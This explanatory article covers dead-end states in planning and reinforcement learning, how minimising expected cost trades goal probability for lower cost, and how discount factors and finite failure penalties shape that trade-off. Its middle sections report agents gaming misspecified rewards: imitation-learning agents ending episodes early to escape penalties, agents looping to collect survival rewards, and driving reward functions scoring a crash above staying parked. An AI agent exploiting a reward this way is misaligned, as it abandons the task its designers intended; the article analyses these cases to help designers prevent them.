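# Dead-end states in planning and reinforcement learning: trading the chance of reaching a goal for lower cost, and the penalties that discourage it

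## Goals, costs and states of no return

In automated planning and reinforcement learning, a dead end is a state from which an agent can no longer reach its goal, such as a crash, a flat battery far from the charger or a missed connection. The agent may be a robot, a route-finding program or anything else that chooses one action after another under uncertainty. It is usually told to reach the goal at the lowest expected cost, so it may prefer a lower-cost route that sometimes fails to a higher-cost one that always succeeds. Designers who want to avoid this can penalize failure, tell the agent to put the chance of success before cost, write the trade-off into a utility function, or cap the probability of failure. All of these methods involve deciding how much time, money or fuel a given reduction in the risk of failure is worth.

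### States, actions and policies

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and costs. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and C(s, a) is the cost of taking a in s. Costs here are positive numbers, such as minutes or litres of fuel. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model can still account for history, because its designer can include any relevant part of it in the state. For example, if a drone's prospects depend on its battery, "over the river with 40% charge" and "over the river with 10% charge" are different states.

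A policy, usually written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Other fields have their own words for it: Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, list strategy, scheduler and controller. Because actions have uncertain outcomes, the same policy can cost 5 on one run and 50 on the next. Its expected total cost from a state s is the average over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability:

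J(π, s) = E{ C(s₀, a₀) + C(s₁, a₁) + C(s₂, a₂) + … }, starting from s₀ = s

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the expectation. The sum has no last term, but it stays finite because, by convention, an agent that enters a goal state stays there and incurs no further cost.

The goal probability, P(π, s), is the probability that policy π ever brings the agent from state s to a goal. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) write it as the sum of the probabilities of first reaching a goal at each time step, with no limit on the number of steps. A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 and improper otherwise.

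For example, a robot facing a stiff door can only push it. Each push costs 1 and lets the robot through to the goal with probability 0.5; otherwise the robot stays where it is. The probabilities of first succeeding on the first, second and third push are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the full series sums to 1. Pushing is therefore a proper policy, even though no fixed number of pushes guarantees success.

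### The stochastic shortest path problem

A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) is an MDP in which the agent must reach a goal state at the lowest expected total cost. If every action had a certain outcome, this would be the ordinary problem of finding the shortest route on a map. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trace the problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Eaton and Zadeh also introduced the idea of a proper policy. Later authors called the problem the first passage problem and transient programming, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis then added the name "stochastic shortest path problem".

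The central tool is the Bellman equation. Let J(s), with no policy named, be the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve from s. Then at every goal state J(s) = 0, and at every other state

J(s) = min over actions a of { C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J(s′) }

where Σ adds up over all possible next states s′. Taking action a costs C(s, a) at once. The sum is the average cost still to come, with each possible next state weighted by its probability. The minimum then picks the action for which the two together are smallest, and a policy that takes such an action in every state is optimal.

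The unknown J appears on both sides of the equation. For the stiff door, which allows only one action, the equation is J = 1 + 0.5 × J + 0.5 × 0, so J = 2. In larger problems, a computer can start from a guess for J and repeatedly update it using the right-hand side, a method called value iteration. For the door, a guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2.

All of this depends on two assumptions, which Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, still treat as standard:

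- Reachability: from every state there is a proper policy.
- Infinite cost of failure: every improper policy has infinite expected cost.

Some versions of the infinite-cost assumption require infinite cost from at least one state, while others require it from every state where the policy might miss the goal. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, notes that the two versions are equivalent. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that under these assumptions the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, value iteration converges to it from any starting guess, and some optimal policy is proper. Their proof covers cases that include a finite set of actions.

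Even when the goal is reachable, the agent may do best by never going there unless failure costs infinity. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, show this with a single state where the agent can either go to the goal at cost b or stay put at cost a per step. Suppose b is positive. If a is also positive, staying forever costs infinity, so the agent should go to the goal. If a is zero, staying forever costs nothing and is the better choice. The Bellman equation then becomes J = min{J, b}, which every J ≤ b satisfies, and value iteration can converge to a wrong solution.

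Positive costs close this loophole because a run that never ends then accumulates unlimited cost. In *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues observe that the infinite-cost assumption is hard to verify directly, and that most solvers for optimal policies instead require every action to have a positive cost.

Discounting can again make the total cost lower for an agent that never reaches the goal. It multiplies each later step's cost by a further factor below 1, so costs in the distant future count for little. With a factor of 0.9, a cost of 1 per step forever adds up to only 10. An agent that could reach the goal immediately at a cost of 12 would therefore have a lower discounted cost if it wandered forever. Hansen gives this as one of the drawbacks of discounting in problems with a goal, while acknowledging that the discounted model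 is widely used.

### Dead ends, avoidable and unavoidable

Now suppose the door has a weak lock. A push costs 1 and opens the door half the time, as before, but the other half of the time the lock jams permanently. The robot then stays outside, still incurring a cost of 1 per step. The jammed state, d, is a dead end because no policy can reach the goal from it. The Bellman equation at d is J(d) = 1 + J(d), which no finite number satisfies, so value iteration's estimate of J(d) grows without bound.

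A state is a dead end only if *no* policy can reach the goal from it. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, distinguishes such states from those that are dead ends only under a particular policy. If the only way to the goal is through a working door, a robot whose policy never pushes the door will not reach the goal, but a better policy could. A robot can also keep moving between dead ends, as when two rooms open only onto each other and the goal is in neither. An MDP specifies its goals but not its dead ends, so a planner has to identify them.

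Strictly, a single dead end anywhere violates the reachability assumption, even if a sensible agent would never visit it. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld found this assumption stricter than necessary. If the starting state is known and some policy reaches the goal from there with probability 1, the dead ends are avoidable, and minimising expected cost still makes sense. It also makes the agent extremely cautious. If costs continue to accumulate in a dead end, any policy that risks entering one has infinite expected cost, so the agent will accept any finite extra cost to avoid even a one-in-a-million risk.

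Grover and colleagues draw a case that fits: a drone can fly to its target past some trees, where wind may push it into a collision, or take a path that keeps clear of them and reaches the target with probability 1. (Their own interest is in how many gusts it takes to defeat a plan, and they attach no probabilities to the gusts.)

Avoidable dead ends complicate the computation. Value iteration updates every state, including dead ends, so it never finishes. Heuristic search methods start from the known initial state with cost estimates that are too low, and revise them only along the policies that currently look best. According to Kolobov and colleagues, the estimates for dead ends then grow until policies leading to them no longer look best, while the estimates for the other states converge. Some well-known heuristic search algorithms need a small change to keep them from updating a dead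 end forever.

Dead ends are unavoidable when every policy risks entering one from the starting state. Expected cost is then infinite for every policy, so an agent minimising it has no basis for choosing between them. A run that never reaches the goal incurs a positive cost at each of infinitely many steps, so its total cost is infinite. Under a policy with goal probability P, such runs have probability 1 − P, which is above zero for every policy when dead ends are unavoidable. Any positive probability of an infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite. A policy that succeeds 99 times in 100 therefore has the same expected cost as one that succeeds once in 100.

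The instruction has to change, and Kolobov and colleagues use two examples to argue that the right change depends on what failure means. In one, someone remembers only on the day that they have an expensive ticket for a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get them there in time, but at enormous expense. A scheduled flight with a layover is far cheaper, but a missed connection means missing the concert. Neither option is certain, so the dead end is unavoidable. But the loss is limited to the price of the ticket, so Kolobov and colleagues conclude that a rational traveller takes the scheduled flight, which supports giving dead ends a finite penalty.

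Kolobov and colleagues' other example is an attempt to climb Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, and they suppose that climbers assign an infinite cost to their own death. Every route then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to choose between them. They propose first maximising the probability of reaching the summit, then comparing costs only between plans that tie on that probability.

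The Everest example is less clear-cut than the concert example because goal probability counts a climber who turns back in bad weather as a failure, just like one who dies, since neither reaches the summit. The paper equates maximising the chance of reaching the summit with minimising the chance of a lethal accident, which is correct only if climbers cannot turn back. A climber who assigned an infinite penalty to death would not attempt the climb. The example still raises the right issue, whether failure has a penalty that can be weighed against the cost of avoiding it, but the model treats all failures alike unless the modeller distinguishes between them.

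### Planning with known odds, and learning them

So far the transition probabilities have been given. That is the situation in planning: the agent, or the people who build it, have a model of the environment and compute a policy before anything happens. Grover and colleagues describe this as the standard assumption in model-based planning, with the qualification that the model may itself come from data. In reinforcement learning the agent starts without the transition probabilities, and often without the costs, and has to estimate them by acting and observing the results. (The learning literature mostly speaks of rewards to be maximised rather than costs to be minimised; a cost of 3 is a reward of −3.)

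Dead ends are a much more serious problem for a learner than for a planner, because a planner can read in its model that the lock jams half the time, while a learner has to jam locks to find out. In a simulator, someone can reset the door after each failure, but outside one the learner may not get another try. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours, which is a problem when some errors are irreversible. Their approach lets the learner ask a mentor instead and apply what it learns to similar states.

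### A three-state example

Cost and success can conflict even in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Kolobov and colleagues give an example with three states: a start s₀, a goal g and a dead end d. At s₀, the agent chooses between two actions.

| Action | Cost | Where it leads | Goal probability P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1 | g with probability 0.5, d with probability 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe | 3 | g with probability 1 | 1 |

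The agent chooses once and cannot try again if the risky action fails. It can avoid the dead end because the safe action never leads there. The safe action costs 2 more and raises the probability of reaching the goal from one half to 1. Which action has the lower expected total cost depends on the cost the agent incurs once it is in d, which the table does not give.

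## How minimising cost leads an agent to accept failure

In the three-state example, the risky action can have the lower total cost for three separate reasons. The dead end may add nothing to the total, so that only the costs of the two actions count. Failure may let the agent avoid later costs. Or discounting may reduce an endless run of costs in the dead end to a small finite sum. In each case the planner computes the minimum correctly, and the agent fails because the costs omit or understate how bad failure is.

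### A dead end that adds no cost

Suppose the process stops without a penalty when the agent enters d. Then J(d) = 0, the same value as at the goal. The risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and the safe action costs 3, so the risky action is optimal and half of all runs fail. The risky action's expected cost would still be 1 if it reached the goal one time in a hundred, or never. Kolobov and colleagues call the cost criterion "oblivious" to goal probability, which affects the choice only when failure changes the expected cost.

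A designer can easily set J(d) to zero without noticing. Reinforcement learning often runs in episodes, separate attempts that end on success, on failure or when time runs out, and the software adds up rewards until the episode ends. Mathematically, the agent then enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where every further reward is zero. Unless the designer adds a reward for success or a penalty for failure, ending the episode adds zero to the total whether the agent crashes or reaches the goal.

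Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, gives an example in which minimising expected cost leads the agent to choose a 5% chance of success over a 95% chance. In the first policy, the agent takes an action that costs 1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to an intermediate state otherwise. From there, a second action costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability. This policy succeeds 95% of the time at an expected cost of 1.1. The other policy starts with an action that costs −1 and leads to the dead end with probability 0.9 and to the intermediate state otherwise. It succeeds only 5% of the time, but its expected cost is −0.9, so it is optimal. The result does not depend on the negative cost. The policy's expected cost is the first action's cost plus 0.1, so it would still be optimal if that action had any cost below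 1.

### A dead end that ends the payments

An agent may also head for a dead end even when it could reach the goal with certainty. Suppose each step costs 1, the goal is ten steps ahead and there is a pit one step to the side. Walking to the goal costs 10, while stepping into the pit costs 1 and ends the process. Stepping into the pit is therefore optimal, although it gives the agent no chance of reaching the goal. The failure itself lowers the total cost, because it spares the agent the other nine steps. The saving grows with the distance to the goal, and the two options tie only when the goal is also one step away.

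A designer who penalises a robot for time or energy at every step, and ends the episode when it falls, risks giving it an incentive to fall. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that responded to this kind of incentive in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q that a given behaviour came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on q. In AIRL, one such algorithm, the reward is log q − log(1 − q), which is negative whenever q is below one half.

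Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most steps bring a negative reward, while the absorbing state at the end brings zero. If q is 0.1, for instance, each step loses about 2.2, so an episode of 100 steps loses about 220, while one that the agent ends after a single step loses only 2.2. Kostrikov and colleagues say that learned agents commonly finish episodes early to avoid further penalty instead of trying to imitate the expert, though they offer this as a general observation, not a measured rate. The incentive is the same as in the pit example, although here the penalties come from a half-trained discriminator instead of a cost that someone specified.

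Kostrikov and colleagues have firmer evidence for the same mechanism with the sign reversed. Another common reward, −log(1 − q), is never negative. They fixed q at 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With no demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score. The reward contained no information about how to hop, but the agent learned to stay up because each further step earned more reward.

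Robotics researchers design rewards to discourage agents from ending an episode early by falling. In *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, a fall ends the episode and the character receives zero reward for the remaining time. The walking controllers in *Shape Your Body* (2026) earn rewards for following a commanded velocity, minus 19 penalties for things such as vertical movement and power use. If the total for a step is negative, the training code replaces it with zero, then adds a small bonus for staying alive. No step's reward can therefore be negative, so the robot can't increase its total by falling over.

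An always-positive reward works well for walking, which has no end point, but when there is a goal to reach, it can produce an agent that never gets there. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a "survival bias", in which the agent loops through the environment collecting rewards instead of completing the task. Kostrikov and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block. With the always-positive reward, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's policy from 600 demonstrations. To address this, they let the algorithm learn a reward for the absorbing state too, so that ending an episode could be good or bad depending on how the expert's episodes ended.

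A designer who wants the agent to hurry has to assign a cost to delay. The agent can then lower its total cost by quitting early, unless failure carries its own penalty.

### A dead end with discounted costs

So far the dead end has stopped the costs. Now let the agent remain in d and pay 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the risky action has infinite expected cost and the agent chooses the safe one. With a discount factor γ, the expected cost of the risky action becomes

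1 + 0.5 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 1 + 0.5 × γ/(1 − γ)

The agent incurs the safe action's cost of 3 immediately, so discounting doesn't change it. The risky action has the lower expected cost when 0.5 × γ/(1 − γ) is less than 2, that is, when γ is below 0.8.

| Discount factor γ | Discounted cost of being in d forever | Expected cost of the risky action | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Risky |
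| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.5 | Safe |
| 0.99 | 99 | 50.5 | Safe |

The discount factor γ thus acts as an implicit dead-end penalty. A dead end that costs c per step has a discounted cost of c/(1 − γ) at the moment of entry. Designers rarely choose γ with this in mind. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note that nearly all the driving papers they examined discount future rewards, which helps deep reinforcement learning algorithms find a solution. When designers choose γ to make training work, they also set the penalty for permanent failure as a side effect.

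The implicit penalty also depends on how often the agent acts. Suppose that being stuck costs 1 per second. With one decision per second and a discount factor of 0.99, being stuck forever costs 100. If an engineer speeds the controller up to 50 decisions per second but keeps the same discount factor, each step costs 0.02 and being stuck forever costs only 0.02/0.01 = 2, which is 50 times less.

The timing of costs on the safe route also matters. If that route takes three steps costing 1 each, instead of one action costing 3, its discounted cost is 1 + γ + γ², and the risky action is cheaper only when γ is below about 0.71. Two problems with the same total costs and probabilities can therefore need different discount factors, because the costs fall at different times.

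Discounting also gives late failures a lower cost than early ones. With a factor of 0.9, a dead end costing 1 per step has a discounted cost of 10 if the agent enters it now, but only about 1.2 if it enters 20 steps later. An agent may therefore gain by delaying a failure that it could have avoided. The same incentive applies to ordinary penalties. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a legged robot that receives its main reward at the end of the episode and incurs penalties along the way, with larger ones while it walks. Discounting gives the robot an incentive to delay those penalties as long as possible.

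### Can a high enough factor solve the problem?

Raising γ above 0.8 fixes the three-state example, but setting γ very close to 1 does not work for every problem. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove this in *GUBS*, along with another theorem that gives the approach some support.

The encouraging theorem concerns a given pair of policies. Either the first has a higher goal probability than the second, or both reach the goal with certainty and the first has the lower expected cost. If the agent also receives a reward on reaching the goal, there is some factor above which the first policy has the lower discounted cost. When the goal probabilities differ, the proof has three steps:

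1. Pick a number of steps n large enough that the better policy's chance of reaching the goal within n steps already exceeds the other policy's chance of ever reaching it.
2. Pick γ close enough to 1 that this lead survives n steps of discounting. In symbols, γⁿ × Pₙ must exceed P′, where Pₙ is the first policy's chance of success within n steps and P′ is the second policy's goal probability.
3. Make the goal reward large enough for this lead to outweigh the better policy's costs, even if its failed runs incur the highest cost in the problem at every step forever.

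The last step of the proof involves the factor 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The goal reward has to grow with it, so the proof does not supply a single reward that works for every discount factor above the threshold. The three-state example needs no goal reward, because it has only one dead end and the policies differ only in how likely they are to enter it.

Freire and Delgado's other theorem is that for any factor whatever, there is a problem in which a policy with a higher goal probability has a higher discounted cost. Their proof uses the three-state example with different numbers. With a factor of 0.99 the risky action costs 50.5, so a safe action costing 51 loses. With 0.999 the risky action costs 500.5, and a safe action costing 501 loses. Someone can always make the safe route a little more expensive. (A fixed dead-end penalty has the same limitation, because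 the penalty threshold differs from one problem to the next.)

Freire and Delgado also tried 16 factors between 0.75 and 0.999999999 on a simulated river crossing. The agent could swim and risk drifting over a waterfall, or take a distant bridge at a cost of 201 and be certain to arrive. The current carried the swimmer downstream with a probability of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 per move. The bridge became optimal only with the strongest current. With the weaker currents, the best policies still entered the water, though their goal probability was very close to 1. They remark that the factor is difficult to set because the goal probability is high only when the factor is close to 1.

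Teichteil-Königsbuch instead objects that discounted cost includes the costs of runs that never reach the goal. He writes that these costs "may attract the policy" away from the highest goal probability. He found no such problem on two standard planning benchmarks, where any discount factor γ above 0.95 worked for one and any above 0.3 worked for the other. In both, every dead-end state has the same running cost, so once γ is high enough, the policy that fails least often also incurs the least cost from failure. He points out that, even then, nobody can know in advance how high γ must be.

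He then built a grid world in which an agent passes through doors, each with a 0.25 probability of closing permanently. After a door closes, every later move costs an extra 1 on one route and an extra 3 on the other. The route with the larger extra cost has the higher probability of reaching the goal. Even with discount factors above 0.99, two standard algorithms that minimise discounted cost failed to find the policy with the best chance of success.

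A still higher discount factor would not have helped. As γ approaches 1, the endless costs of failed runs outweigh all other costs, so the choice of route depends on the probability of failure multiplied by the running cost afterwards. With an ordinary cost of 1 per move, that running cost is 2 on the first route and 4 on the second. The agent therefore chooses the first route unless it fails more than twice as often as the second.

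In a variant of the grid, both routes had the same goal probability, and the algorithms found the maximum. But they chose the route whose failed runs had a lower cost, even though its successful runs had a much higher average cost. Teichteil-Königsbuch regards it as a mistake to count the cost of failed runs at all. That seems right if the running cost is only there to penalise failure, but it is less obvious if the cost is real. For example, a vehicle's owner has reason to care whether it breaks down on a busy road or a quiet one.

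### Mis-stated objectives and intended trade-offs

An agent that accepts some risk of failure may be doing what its designer wants. Freire and Delgado introduce their river example with a bridge 10,000 metres away, and argue that a person should accept a small increase in risk to save a large cost. The traveller with the concert ticket faces a similar choice. Suppose the private jet costs 20,000, the scheduled flight costs 300, the ticket cost 500 and the chance of missing the connection is 20%. The scheduled flight has an expected cost of 300 + 0.2 × 500 = 400. The traveller is right to risk the connection, because the jet would cost 19,700 more to avoid an expected loss of 100.

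If the calculation leaves out the ticket, the lowest-cost plan is to stay at home, at a cost of zero. Nobody who had bought the ticket would want that plan, so the objective omits something the traveller cares about. Likewise, no designer in the pit example would give up the goal to save nine steps. Whether accepting failure is reasonable or the result of a mis-stated objective depends on whether the model's penalty for failure matches the cost the designer would accept to avoid it. We cannot tell this from the agent's behaviour alone, since a traveller who misses a connection may have weighed the risk well or badly.

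Knox and colleagues draw a related distinction between outcomes that people value and behaviour that merely tends to go with them. People care about both fuel use and collisions. A penalty for using fuel discourages acceleration, even where acceleration would avoid a crash, but if the weights are correct, collisions count for so much more that the fuel penalty hardly affects how often they happen. Staying in lane, however, has no value in itself, and a penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Of the 19 papers they reviewed, 13 clearly rewarded or penalised this second kind of behaviour.

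They also devised a test of what a reward function implies about risk, which compares three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. People would presumably rather leave the car parked than have it crash, but seven of the nine reward functions for which the scores could be calculated scored the crash higher.

For the remaining two, a preference for parking over crashing was not enough. Knox and colleagues worked out the success rate p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

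score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

If success scores 10, parking 0 and a crash −40, then p is 0.8, and the car should set out even if nearly one trip in five ends in a crash. To make it stay parked unless it crashes less than once in a million trips, the designer would have to score a crash at about −10 million. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. The most cautious would have approved a driver that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

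It seems unlikely that anyone intended such a trade-off. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. Designers can do this without ever considering how many crashes a completed trip is worth.

One argument for low crash penalties is that an unskilled agent penalised heavily for every collision may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the right penalty for a crash does not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it, as the driving improves, to the level that people would accept on a real road.

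## A fixed penalty for failure: how it works and how large it must be

The most direct way to discourage failure is to assign it a fixed penalty. Kolobov and colleagues do this in a planning model called fSSPUDE, for a stochastic shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends and a finite penalty. The dead-end penalty, D, has the same units as the other costs. Unlike the implicit penalty in a discount factor, D does not depend on when the agent fails or how many decisions it makes per second.

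### Charging only at dead ends

Kolobov and colleagues found two problems with the obvious rule, which adds a penalty D when the agent enters a dead end and then stops the process. The planner has no advance list of dead ends to which it could apply the penalty. The rule can also assign a higher cost to a state from which the agent can still reach the goal than to a dead end.

Their example is a state s with a single action. The action leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise, and it costs ε(D + 1). The expected cost from s is therefore

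J(s) = ε(D + 1) + ε × 0 + (1 − ε) × D = D + ε

If D is 10 and ε is 0.1, the action has a cost of 1.1 and J(s) is 1.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1. A planner choosing between a route to s and a route of equal cost to a dead end would choose the dead end, even though s still gives it a 10% chance of reaching the goal.

A high enough penalty corrects any one state of this kind. If the action still costs 1.1 and D rises to 20, J(s) is 19.1, which is less than D. Kolobov and colleagues say that a higher penalty can't resolve this because J(s) always exceeds D by ε, but that holds in their example only because they made the action's cost rise with D. However, for every D, some problem contains a state where J(s) exceeds D.

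The rule forces the agent to take an action that isn't worth its cost. When D is 10, the action costs 1.1 but saves only 1 on average, because it has a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the penalty. An agent free to stop at s would do so.

### The option to give up

Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent stop. In every state it has an extra action, giving up, which costs D and ends the process. The Bellman equation becomes

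J(s) = min{ D, min over actions a of { C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J(s′) } }

The inner minimum is the ordinary Bellman equation, and the outer one takes the smaller of its result and D, the cost of giving up. No state can now cost more than a dead end. In the example above, the agent gives up at s, so J(s) = D.

This change turns the problem back into an ordinary SSP. In the mathematics, giving up takes the agent to the goal at a cost of D, so there is a policy that ends at the goal with probability 1 from every state. A policy that neither reaches the goal nor gives up still has infinite cost, because every action has a positive cost. Both standard assumptions hold again, and so do the guarantees for value iteration and heuristic search. (The goal here is only a bookkeeping device. An agent that gives up has not completed its task, and P counts only the runs that do.)

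The planner no longer needs a list of dead ends. For the jammed door, the equation J(d) = 1 + J(d) becomes J(d) = min{D, 1 + J(d)}, whose solution is D. If D is 10 and value iteration starts from a guess of 0, the estimate rises by 1 with each update and stops at 10. When the robot faces the working door with the weak lock, giving up costs 10 and pushing costs 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so it pushes.

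The cap has to apply at every state the agent might reach. If it applied only to the total cost from the start, any policy that risked a dead end would cost D, whether the risk was one in two or one in a million, because its uncapped total would be infinite. Kolobov and colleagues' formula for the cost of a policy can be read as capping only this total, but their Bellman equation and their calculation for the three-state example both apply the cap at every state.

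Some planning software already worked this way before anyone had published the theory. Kolobov and colleagues mention miniGPT, a package by Bonet and Geffner that takes a value of D from the user and applies the capped equation.

An agent that learns by acting needs a way to give up that it can physically carry out. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds the same action to a learning algorithm and interprets it as a reset, as when someone frees a stuck robot at a cost of D. The algorithm can't tell at first whether it is stuck or merely slow, so it limits the length of each attempt and then resets. The limit for attempt k is 6 × (D/c) × log(2√k) steps, where c is the lowest cost of any action, so the agent keeps trying for longer when a reset costs more. With D at 100 and c at 1, the limit is about 416 steps for the first attempt and about 1,800 for the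 hundredth.

### The exchange rate between cost and success

Consider a policy that gives up only when it is in a dead end. Let c now stand for its expected cost up to the moment it reaches the goal or fails. It fails with probability 1 − P and then pays D, so its expected total cost is

c + (1 − P) × D

Now compare a safer policy, with cost c₁ and goal probability P₁, with a cheaper one, with c₂ and P₂. The safer policy has the lower total when

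c₁ + (1 − P₁) × D < c₂ + (1 − P₂) × D

Moving the costs to one side and the penalties to the other gives

D > (c₁ − c₂) / (P₁ − P₂)

The agent chooses the safer policy when the penalty D exceeds the difference in expected cost divided by the difference in goal probability. In the three-state example, the safe action costs 2 more than the risky one and raises the goal probability by 0.5, so the agent chooses it when D is above 2/0.5 = 4.

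D therefore sets how much extra cost the agent will accept to lower its probability of failure. With a penalty of 500, it will accept up to 5 units of extra cost to lower that probability by one percentage point, whether from 50% to 49% or from 1% to zero. Raising D never makes the agent choose a policy with a lower probability of reaching the goal, because each extra unit of penalty adds more to the cost of the policy that fails more often.

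The same formula covers giving up at the start, where the cost c and the goal probability P are both zero. A policy is better than giving up when D is greater than c/P, or equivalently when its expected cost c is less than P × D, the expected payment if the agent received D for reaching the goal and nothing for failing. A penalty of D for failure therefore leads to the same choices as a reward of D for success, provided the agent can give up at any time.

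### Three ranges of D in one example

If the agent in the three-state example can give up, it has three choices at the start. Giving up costs D, the risky action costs 1 + 0.5 × D in total, and the safe action costs 3.

| Penalty D | Give up | Risky action | Safe action | Best choice | Goal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | Give up | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Tie: give up or risky | 0 or 0.5 |
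| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | Risky | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Tie: risky or safe | 0.5 or 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | Safe | 1 |

With a penalty below 2, the agent doesn't try to reach the goal, because even the risky action costs more than the half of the penalty it would save on average. Between 2 and 4 the agent takes the risky action, and above 4 it takes the safe one. The penalty threshold, above which every cost-optimal policy reaches the goal with the highest possible probability, is therefore 4.

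When the penalty is exactly 4, the two policies have the same expected cost, so a planner that minimises expected cost may return either, even though one of them fails half the time. Kolobov and colleagues use this tie to show that a penalty at or below the threshold guarantees nothing about the probability of reaching the goal.

The goal probability also changes in jumps. Raising D from 3.9 to 4.1 eliminates every failure, but raising it further to 4,000 has no effect. Otsubo objects to the model because it is unclear how the penalty relates to the resulting probability of failure. Someone who wants the agent to fail at most once in a hundred runs can't work out D from that number alone. They have to choose a D, solve the problem, see how often the resulting policy fails, and try again. In some problems, no D produces the policy they want.

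### Why every finite problem has a threshold

Freire and Delgado prove that for any two policies with different goal probabilities, there is a penalty above which the more reliable policy has the lower cost. They calculate this penalty by dividing the more reliable policy's cost by the difference in goal probability, ignoring the less reliable policy's cost. For the three-state example, this gives a penalty of 3/0.5 = 6, which is more than the 4 needed.

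To extend this from two policies to a whole problem, one penalty has to be large enough for every pair. Kolobov (2013), in *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty*, his doctoral dissertation, shows that a penalty of this kind always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. The argument compares the most a less reliable policy could save with the least it must lose:

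1. Take the highest and lowest expected costs that any policy can have from any state, leaving out the penalty. The difference between them is the most that one policy can save over another.
2. For each policy and state, work out how far the goal probability falls short of the best possible. The smallest shortfall that isn't zero is the least that an unreliable policy can give up.
3. Divide the first number by the second. If D is larger than the result, an unreliable policy's extra penalties always outweigh its savings.

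The second step requires finitely many states and actions. There are then finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so the smallest shortfall is above zero. If there were infinitely many policies, the shortfalls could get arbitrarily close to zero, and the division could give no finite answer. The theorem guarantees only the highest goal probability, which is weaker than the 2012 paper's claim that a large enough D and an infinite penalty have identical optimal policies.

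The proof shows that a sufficient penalty exists but gives little help in finding one. The formula depends on the cost and goal probability of every policy, and a problem with 20 states and two actions in each has about a million policies. Kolobov knows of no principled way to choose the penalty D, but says it is often easy to guess by looking at the problem.

The evidence that a guessed penalty can work comes from 21 benchmark problems that Kolobov and colleagues took from two planning competitions. They examined each problem for a penalty that seemed easy to justify, and 500 produced the highest possible goal probability in every case. They confirmed this by also solving the problems with a method that maximises goal probability directly. A user who has only the penalty method cannot check the guess this way.

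Choosing an enormous penalty to avoid having to guess well can make planning much slower if the planner can't recognise dead ends quickly. When Kolobov and colleagues tried 500 million on the same problems, the planner took at most 1.5 times as long as before. It was using heuristics that recognised most dead ends and immediately assigned them a cost of D. When they turned the heuristics off, the planner became slower by orders of magnitude. In a dead end that costs 1 per step, an estimate that starts at zero needs 500 million updates to reach the cap.

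A very large penalty also makes the agent accept high costs for small reductions in its probability of failure. If D is 500 million and costs are in dollars, an agent delivering a parcel will spend up to $5 million to lower that probability by one percentage point, which few people would want.

### Why no penalty works for every problem

But Freire and Delgado also prove that for any D, however large, there is a problem in which the less reliable policy has the lower cost. As with discounting, the proof makes the safe action's cost high enough that the agent prefers the risky one. If D is 500 and the safe action in the three-state example costs 501, the agent chooses the risky action, whose expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 500 = 251. It would choose the safe action only if the penalty were above 500/0.5 = 1,000.

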